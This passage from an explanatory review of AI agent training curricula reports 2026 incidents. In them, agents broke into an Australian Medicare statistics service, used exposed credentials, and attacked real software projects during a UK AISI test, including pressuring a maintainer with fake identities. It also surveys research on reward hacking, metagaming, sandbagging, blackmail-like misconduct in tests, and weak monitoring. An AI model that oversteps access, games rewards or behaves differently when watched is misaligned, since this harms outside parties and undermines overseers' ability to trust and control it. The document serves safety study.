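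None of the main results counts unsafe events separately from success. Corecraft comes close, because Mehta and colleagues report that models sometimes issue wrong refunds or reveal customers' personal data, and some criteria check company policy. But these failures go into the same score as all the others. If a task has ten criteria and one is not to reveal another customer's address, an agent that fails only that one fails the task but still earns a training reward of 0.9, the same as an agent that fails only a formatting criterion. Scoring unsafe events separately would distinguish the two.

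The transfer tests also took place in other simulations, with no real customers. They are evidence that practice in one artificial environment helps in another, which is a weaker result than those from robots that walked and flew in the real world.

### The Medicare incident

In June 2026, an experimental OpenAI agent broke into a statistics service run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. The model was for internal use only and lacked some of the safeguards in OpenAI's public products. According to the company's statement, quoted in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), its task was to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. It was supposed to use published statistics, but when it had difficulty finding them,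 it gained access to non-public parts of the service and searched internal files and source code for the answer.

OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent saw anyone's medical records. In its first email to Services Australia, OpenAI also said there was no evidence of access to credentials, such as passwords or access keys, but the later statement lists credentials among what the agent retrieved. OpenAI's models also reached other Australian services that month. In one case, agents found an exposed access key and used it to query a Victorian health reporting system. In another, they tried and failed to get past access controls, but collected health statistics that seem to have been public already.

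Nobody stopped the Medicare agent at the time. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on documents released in parliament. The breach happened on 19 June. OpenAI had recorded it internally by 12 August, after reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", and notified Services Australia on 10 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised the delay. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that he said investigators would also ask why the government's own systems had missed the breach.

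Such incidents are hard to rule out in advance partly because agents run so many times. If an agent does no harm in 3,000 test runs, that rules out only harm rates above about 1 in 1,000. At that rate, a billion runs would include about a million harmful ones.

### Was it training or evaluation?

OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) says that its models gained unauthorised access "during internal training and evaluation", but doesn't specify which breaches happened in training and which in evaluation. News reports differ. BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal* says the Medicare breach was part of a training exercise and the models' use of the other sites was part of an evaluation. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026), a report on a parliamentary hearing in October, says OpenAI attributed the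 breaches to evaluation. However, OpenAI's explanation that such research questions train a model to find and interpret public information suggests that the breaches happened during training.

Some other incidents from 2026 are easier to classify:

| Incident | Training or evaluation? |
|---|---|
| Medicare statistics service | Not established |
| Other Australian government services | Not established |
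| OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face, an AI platform | Evaluation |
| OpenAI model that gained live internet access and was caught by new monitoring | Training |
| UK AI Security Institute's cyber test | Evaluation |

The difference between training and evaluation matters because training changes the policy. If an agent breaks into a server during training, finds the right answer and earns a reward for it, the next update makes breaking in more likely. The agent has learned a form of reward hacking, or scoring well in a way its developers didn't intend. In an evaluation, the policy stays the same, so the damage is limited to what the agent does in the test. Training also repeats tasks many times. In Corecraft, for example, the agent attempts every task 16 times per pass.

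### A test with live internet access

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests how well AI agents can carry out cyberattacks, normally in cyber ranges, which are closed networks that imitate real ones. *UK's AI watchdog catches Anthropic and OpenAI's agent going rogue in test* (Shivam, 2026) describes a test that AISI ran from 25 to 28 July 2026 under two unusual conditions. AISI gave the agents live internet access so that they could find their own tools, as a real attacker would, and switched off the safeguards against misuse to measure the models' full ability.

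AISI ran the test 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs, an agent went beyond the test and targeted real people or organisations, taking 19 such actions in total. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. A human reviewer rejected the code. In its technical report, quoted by Willison (2026), AISI says that the attempts failed and that it knows of no real-world harm.

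AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the incident about an hour after discovering it. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, says the common failure in this and similar incidents was a lack of monitoring. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, defends the experiment as good science but agrees that AISI should have had monitoring designed for the experiment from the start.

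Live access made the attack possible but doesn't fully explain why the agent attacked. Anthropic later restarted models from the same point in the record of the test. According to Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of these replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models.

In its own replays, AISI told Mythos 5 that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, and the attack rate didn't fall, so the agent wasn't simply short of information. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026) reports that the model often justified continuing by wrongly concluding that the target was simulated, and never made the opposite mistake. This error is worrying for agents that practise in simulations, because an agent that mistakes the real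 world for another exercise may ignore the consequences of its actions. However, the replays used finished models, so they can't show whether practice in simulations caused the error.

### Closed replicas or the live internet?

After these incidents, both organisations moved towards closed environments. OpenAI blocked live internet access in the affected research environments and now gives agents stored copies of web pages. It also paused training and evaluation with tools for its most capable models until it has more safeguards. AISI decided to run future evaluations without internet access, according to Punto Informatico's *Claude Mythos 5*.

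Developers can reset a closed replica to undo any damage, and they can record everything the agent changes. They may not need the live internet to discover dangerous behaviour. Kumari reports that other models also made unauthorised attacks on software projects in AISI's simulated tests. But closed environments can leak. The Indian Express' *From Australia’s Medicare to US government websites* describes an OpenAI agent that exchanged messages with an outside chatbot from a restricted environment.

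The case against closed replicas is that they are too unlike the real internet. The OpenApps results show how much an agent's success can change with an app's appearance, and the internet varies far more than the six apps in OpenApps. A stored web page also can't time out, require a password or change while the agent is reading it. In a cyber test, an agent without its usual tools may appear less capable than it is. It may also notice that it is being tested and behave differently.

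Most of these objections are reasons to build better replicas. Developers can vary the pages and add errors and password barriers without connecting the agent to anyone else's server. The case for using replicas is strongest in training, where the agent makes many more attempts and can learn a harmful shortcut as a habit. Live access is easier to justify for a short evaluation of a fixed policy, when developers can't answer the question using a replica.

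However, more realistic errors could make an agent more dangerous if developers don't also measure cost. Liu and colleagues want agents to recover from failed tool calls by themselves. An agent should usually try again when a request times out, but it should stop when a website denies access. If the reward depends only on finding the answer, the agent may learn to treat both as obstacles. Chetan Arora, a software engineering researcher at Monash University, told The Indian Express that monitoring systems should treat repeated attempts after a refusal as a warning sign. A replica could record the same behaviour as a cost. For example, each attempt to get around a refusal could add 1 to the cost, with a limit of 0, while retries after a timeout would add nothing.

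Developers will still need some data from the live internet to find out what their replicas lack. Kaufmann and colleagues corrected their drone simulator with 50 seconds of real flight, during which the policy didn't learn. A comparable step for a software agent would be a small number of runs with a fixed policy, a list of permitted websites and no ability to log in or send anything. Monitoring alone would be a weak safeguard. When the OpenAI agent contacted the outside chatbot, the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. A software agent can send thousands of requests in those 18 minutes, which is far longer than the second or so a safety driver needs to take over a car.

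## What can an agent wrongly learn in simple environments?

An agent can pass every test in an early stage and still have learned something that makes it dangerous later. It may have learned a goal that matches the intended one only in simple conditions, or a way to exploit flaws in the reward. It may behave well only when its surroundings look like a test, or lose its safe habits when later stages stop rewarding them.

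### The wrong goal

Suppose every street in a delivery robot's simulator ends at the customer's door. Driving to the address and driving to the end of the street then earn the same reward, so training doesn't favour either goal. On a real street with the address halfway along, the robot may drive skilfully past it. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*. The agent remains competent in new conditions but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training.

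*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) shows how an agent can learn the wrong goal in CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts on the left and is rewarded for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end during training. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still dodged enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. The researchers argue that a capable agent with the wrong goal can do more damage than an incompetent one.

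Simple stages make this mistake more likely because designers often simplify them by removing variation. A test for promotion to the next stage can't detect the mistake if it uses the same kind of level. For example, the CoinRun agent would pass any test in which the coin was at the end.

A little variation in training can help a lot, but how much is needed depends on the task. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of training levels, the agent went for the coin much more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a replication in which spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for the agent to collect them anywhere. But when Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in a maze where the cheese was always in the top right corner, it learned to head for the corner, and it kept relying on location until the cheese could appear over quite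 a large area.

Varying the goal's position doesn't resolve every ambiguity either. In another maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow line whose position varied. The goal was always yellow and always a line, so the agent couldn't learn from training whether colour or shape mattered. When it later had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it went to the gem 89% of the time.

### Finding levels that expose the wrong goal

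A designer who knows about the coin problem can move the coin, but designers often don't know what else an agent might have wrongly learned. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses an algorithm to search for levels that reveal such problems. The algorithm looks for levels with high regret, which is the gap between the best achievable score and the agent's score.

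They call a level *distinguishing* if an agent can do well at the wrong goal there while doing badly at the intended one. Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training, and scale the return so that it lies between 0 and 1. Training is never perfect, so suppose it ends somewhere within ε of the best possible average return. Ordinary training can then produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal everywhere if

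$$\alpha \le \varepsilon$$

For example, if the address is halfway along the street in only one of every 1,000 levels, a robot that always drives to the end loses at most 0.001 of its average return. If training stops once the average return is within 0.01 of the best, it may never correct this behavior.

Minimax regret training instead tries to make the agent's largest regret on any level as small as possible. The agent can see which level it is in, so a perfect policy would have zero regret on all of them. A policy within ε of that ideal satisfies

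$$V^*(\theta) - V(\pi,\theta) \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every level } \theta$$

where *V*(π, θ) is the policy's expected return on level θ and *V*\* is the best possible one. The robot that drives past the address has a regret close to 1 on that level, so it fails this condition however rare the level is. The guarantee also holds if the mixture of levels changes completely after training, as long as the levels themselves belong to the set that the algorithm can search.

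Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this with simulated mice in mazes. When the cheese was usually in the corner, domain randomisation produced the right goal only if about 10% of training levels distinguished reaching the cheese from reaching the corner. All the regret-based methods succeeded with 1%. When the most flexible one, ACCEL, could calculate regret exactly, it succeeded in all three tasks at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels they tried, down to one in 100,000.

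Developers usually have to estimate regret, which is harder. In one task, the mouse collected keys to open chests. Training levels mostly had many chests and few keys, so collecting every key was sensible. In the distinguishing levels, keys were plentiful and chests were scarce. The mouse rarely earned a high return there by luck, so the estimate of the best possible return was too low, and ACCEL did worse than domain randomisation.

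The method also can't replay a revealing level that it never encounters. When the training levels included no revealing ones, ACCEL succeeded only if its random edits could create them. Finally, the reward has to be correct in these unusual levels. If the simulator rewards the robot for reaching the end of the street, searching for high regret won't teach it to stop at the address.

### Exploiting the reward

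*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) studies reward hacking, in which an agent exploits flaws in its reward. The experiments use text versions of the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small test environments from 2017. Each agent receives a visible reward, while the researchers keep a hidden score for what they want the agent to do.

In the Boat Race environment, the agent earns reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction, but the intended task is to complete laps. After reinforcement learning, language models with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters moved back and forth over a single arrow. Their visible reward settled at about 22 and their hidden score for the intended task near 0, compared with a maximum of about 50. Both scores were near the bottom of the scale before training, so the gap came from the training.

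The algorithm compared attempts in groups of four and reinforced the better ones. If a model completes a lap in one attempt in 1,000, only about 0.4% of groups contain a lap. From the other groups, the model can only learn to cross the nearest arrow more efficiently. A language model starts out competent enough to find the nearest reward immediately, so it may stop exploring before it finds anything better.

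Çağatan and Zhao tried to fix this by asking the model to explore, showing it more of its own history, rewarding more random output, and giving it finer feedback on individual steps. None of these removed the exploits. However, training worked well in an environment where the visible reward matched the intended task and only the layout changed.

Even rewards that look harmless can teach dangerous shortcuts. In another environment, the agent had to reach a goal on an island and lost a point for every step, a penalty much like the time penalty for Sorokin and colleagues' pavement robot. The smaller models learned to walk straight into the water, because that ended the episode and they lost fewer points by failing early.

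An agent can also get good results by accident. One large model had a nearly perfect hidden score in a test of whether an agent lets people switch it off, but its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the switch-off tile for an object to collect. A promotion test based on the score alone would have counted this as safe behaviour.

### When cheating spreads

An agent that learns reward hacking in a harmless practice environment may carry the habit into later stages. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes a study of four training games with deliberate loopholes. In one, models graded their own answers and only occasionally faced an audit, and they learned to report success whether or not they were right. Exploits learned in one game could transfer to another or help a model discover new ones faster. Models trained on a cheating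 model's output also cheated more.

A model can learn reward hacking before reinforcement learning starts. In the *Countdown-Code* (2026) experiments, models that had picked it up from example solutions cheated far more once reinforcement learning began, and went on to cheat in kinds of task they had not practised.

Cheating on code can also lead to misconduct unrelated to code. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic reported this in November 2025, and *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reproduced it with an openly available model, Llama-3.3-70B. Jose and Stastny gave the model 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, so an honest solution would fail. The model could pass by writing the expected answers into its program or by ending the program before the tests ran. After 24 training steps, it cheated almost every time.

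The researchers then tested the model in unrelated situations. In one, it could use blackmail to stop its employer from introducing a system that monitors its internal workings. In another, it could frame a human colleague for breaking financial rules so that its employer would expand the use of AI. Models that had learned to cheat misbehaved more across these and other tests. Training in a version of the environment without the loopholes did not increase misbehavior.

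A simple change also prevented the spread. Jose and Stastny told the model during training that its only goal was to pass the tests and that reward hacking was acceptable there, a technique called *inoculation prompting*. The model still learned to cheat, but elsewhere it behaved about as well as models that had never learned to. A plausible explanation is that cheating with permission doesn't teach the model that it is a system that breaks rules. The technique isn't fully reliable, since another replication that Jose and Stastny cite found no measurable benefit.

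In the largest experiment of this kind, Anthropic's *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026) trained a large Claude model on 80 of the company's own environments that were known to be hackable. In simulations based on the summer's security incidents, including the UK AI Security Institute's test, the resulting model stole credentials and attacked outside systems, even after describing those systems as real. Before this training, the model never made an unauthorised attack.

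Qi and colleagues tentatively conclude that reward hacking in training plausibly contributed to the real incidents. Their experiment shows that reward hacking can cause such behaviour, but not that it did so in those cases. The result gives developers a reason to fix loopholes in practice environments even when the cheating does no damage there. The problem is also hard to detect, since the model looked well behaved in tests with no obvious grader.

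### Recognising the exercise

A language model can learn to reason about how its developers are testing it. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI call this *metagaming*, a term borrowed from games, where it means using outside knowledge to decide how to play. A metagaming model might avoid a forbidden tool because a monitor could detect it, or look for hidden tests before deciding whether to falsify a result.

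One study examined part of the training of OpenAI's o3 model that aimed only to improve its abilities. In tests of the model's conduct, the share of answers in which it reasoned that its conduct was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this training included no such tests. The model also reasoned more often about grading and oversight in general, including in tests of ability. Longer reasoning did not explain the increase, because it also occurred in an environment where the reasoning stayed about the same length.

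Metagaming is not harmful in itself, and the rate of misconduct did not clearly rise or fall with it. But when a model metagames, its good conduct may not show how it would behave unchecked. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) describes a model that could cheat on a programming task but doesn't, because it reasons that a grader would probably catch it. This model is *reward-seeking* even though it isn't reward hacking, since its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. It may cheat if it later concludes that nobody is checking.

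Suppose developers think there is an 80% chance that an agent is safe everywhere and a 20% chance that it is safe only when it recognises a test. They run 1,000 tests in an obviously artificial environment and see no misconduct. Both kinds of agent would produce this result, so the chance that the agent is safe everywhere is still 80%.

Now suppose the tests are realistic enough that the agent recognises only half of them, and that an unsafe agent misbehaves in 1% of those it doesn't recognise. An unsafe agent would then misbehave in 0.5% of all tests, and would have less than a 1% chance of passing all 1,000. If the agent did pass them all, the developers' confidence that it is safe would rise from 80% to 99.8%, whereas the same number of artificial tests would leave it at 80%.

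This problem can arise even in an agent that doesn't reason in words. In one game that IBM Research describes, models learned to behave safely when a request was written in one style and unsafely when it was written in another. An auditor who writes formally could miss harmful answers to users who make typing errors. Similarly, a robot could in principle learn to depend on a simulator's perfectly clean images.

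Training a model to behave well may not remove metagaming. Schoen and Nitishinskaya compared o3 at the end of its ability training with the version that OpenAI released after further training, including training in good conduct:

| Test | Metagaming before | Metagaming after | Misconduct before | Misconduct after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsifying a log | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |
| Deliberately answering badly | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |

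The apparent success in the first row may mean that the model learned to be honest or that it learned to stop writing down its reasoning about the test, and the researchers can't yet tell which. Penalising a model for mentioning tests is also risky, because the easiest way to avoid the penalty may be to leave that reasoning unwritten.

A better response is to vary the features that reveal a test and compare the results. In the test that tempted the model to answer badly, the researchers told it that a high score would block its release, while in a second version they told it that a low score would. The model's reasoning about the evaluation increased during training only in the first version, which suggests that the incentive mattered as well as the appearance of a test. Developers can also monitor the agent in actual use, where its behavior is more informative than in a test.

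Even after realistic tests, an agent can still make the opposite error and mistake the real world for an exercise, as Mythos 5 did. Developers therefore need an agent that behaves the same way in both settings, rather than one that is better at telling them apart.

### Losing safe habits

A neural network uses the same weights for many skills, so an update that improves the agent in its current stage can damage a skill it learned earlier, which researchers call *forgetting*. The agent won't relearn the skill if the current stage doesn't require it. Safe habits are especially vulnerable because they often slow the agent down. If a delivery robot learns to stop at kerbs and then trains on streets without cars, stopping only delays it, and training will tend to remove the habit.

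Longer training on a hand-made curriculum made a legged robot worse at crossing obstacles. Further training can also undo good conduct in language models. Jose and Stastny cite a 2026 study by Korbak and colleagues in which the effects of training for good conduct at an intermediate stage often did not last.

The usual remedy is to keep some of the old stages in the mix. Suppose stopping at a kerb costs 0.1 points in lost time on every trip. On an old street with cars, failing to stop causes a collision one time in five, for a penalty of 10 points, so stopping saves 2 points on average. If a fraction *f* of the practice trips use old streets and the robot can't tell the two kinds apart, stopping is worthwhile when

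$$2f > 0.1$$

or when more than 5% of trips use old streets. If a collision happens only one time in 50, stopping saves just 0.2 points per trip, and more than half the trips have to use old streets. A small share of old material may therefore preserve a skill that the agent needs constantly, but not a habit that prevents rare accidents. A separate cost limit or a larger penalty for collisions would protect that habit better.

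The calculation also assumes that the robot can't recognise the old streets. If they look simpler, it can learn to stop only there. Designers should therefore add cars to the realistic streets too, instead of just replaying the original lesson. Regret-based methods also store old levels, but they favour those with high regret, so they may discard a safety lesson that the agent has mastered.

An early lesson can also fail even if the agent still appears to remember it. Before the programming exercises, Jose and Stastny trained some models on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix weaknesses. They hoped this would work like the inoculation prompt. The models described reward hacking favourably and kept to that view in debates. But after learning to cheat, they misbehaved more than models that had never seen the documents,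 scoring 0.37 to 0.55 on a combined measure of misconduct, compared with 0.25 to 0.36.

The documents worked when they created a new association, such as one between reward hacking and a particular ethical view, but not when they had to override an existing one. A developer who only questioned the models after the early stage would have concluded that the lesson had worked. Developers therefore need to repeat each stage's safety tests after every later stage, and to test the agent's behaviour as well as its stated views.

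### Good behaviour can spread too

If narrow bad habits can spread, good ones might too. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues tested this at OpenAI in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (2026). They described 15 traits, such as truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about risks, and used a language model to generate realistic conversations that put each trait under pressure. In one conversation, an engineer wants to update hundreds of working warehouse robots within 50 minutes so that their lights look brighter for an important visitor. A good answer avoids a risky update to the whole fleet and offers a safer alternative.

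These conversations made up 5% of the model's reinforcement learning, and ordinary training data made up the rest. A comparison model received the same amount of training with ordinary data only. Jagadeesh and colleagues tested both models on 53 evaluations not used in training, covering deception, reward hacking, health advice and other subjects. The model trained on the traits did better on 44 of them, and its average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant.

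A model that practised the traits only in conversations about health improved on 17 evaluations unrelated to health, including tests of reward hacking in code. Another model, which practised them with no health or science conversations, also gave better answers about health. The improvements therefore didn't come only from practising the subjects in the tests.

The good habits also seemed to last. Jagadeesh and colleagues trained two models to give bad medical advice, and the one that had practised the beneficial traits kept much more of its good conduct on other subjects. However, the comparison model had received no reinforcement learning, so some of the resistance to the bad training may have come from reinforcement learning in general.

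This is encouraging for curricula, because developers may not need to train agents on every dangerous situation if they can teach a general habit in a few realistic ones. But the training used conversations, and an agent that answers well may still act badly with live tools. The model also improved on a test of deceptive tool use that it had not practised, though this is only one such test.

### Does more variety help?

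The remedies for wrong goals and recognisable tests both involve more varied training. But variety may have a disadvantage for language models, because it favours any strategy that works in every environment, including trying to please the grader.

Biologists use an equation published by George Price in 1970 to describe how natural selection changes a trait, and *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies it to language models. Its selection term is

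$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w}$$

Here *z* is 1 if an attempt shows the trait and 0 if it doesn't, *w* is how strongly training reinforces the attempt, and the bars mean averages. Suppose a model reasons about its grader in 10% of attempts, and training reinforces those attempts 1.5 times as strongly as the others. The share rises to about 14% after one round and, if the ratio stays at 1.5, to about 87% after ten. The reasoning can spread even if it doesn't cause the higher reward, because it tends to occur in the more successful attempts.

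In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues develop a framework for measuring which pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of training, more variety favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. Suppose a model trains for 1,000 rounds. In a single environment, a trick that works only there can be reinforced in every round. If the rounds are split evenly across 100 environments, each such trick can be reinforced in only 10, but working out what the grader rewards can be reinforced in all 1,000. In the simple mathematical model in *Physics of RL*, enough variety can likewise make reward-seeking dominant even if it is very rare at first.

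The experimental evidence is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of o3 from different points in its training and taught each one that its grader preferred one thing and its users or developers another. Later versions followed the grader's preference more often. But *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment with Olmo 3, an openly documented model, and did not find the effect. Reinforcement learning therefore does not always produce reward-seeking. Neither experiment varied the number of environments while keeping the amount of training fixed, which would test the prediction directly.

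The concern also applies to some agents more than others. A small network that steers a simulated mouse has no concept of a grader, so training it in varied mazes can correct its goal without this side effect. A language model, however, may already know how developers train and score such systems before its first episode.

The beneficial-trait results are compatible with the framework, because honesty is also a strategy that works everywhere if every environment rewards it. But a model that had only learned to please graders might improve on many of the same evaluations. The reduction in reward hacking is some evidence against this explanation, though a reward-seeking model might also refrain from cheating if it expected a hidden check. To distinguish honesty from pleasing graders, developers have to test the model where honesty and the grader's apparent preference lead to different actions,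 as the o3 experiment did for graders and users.
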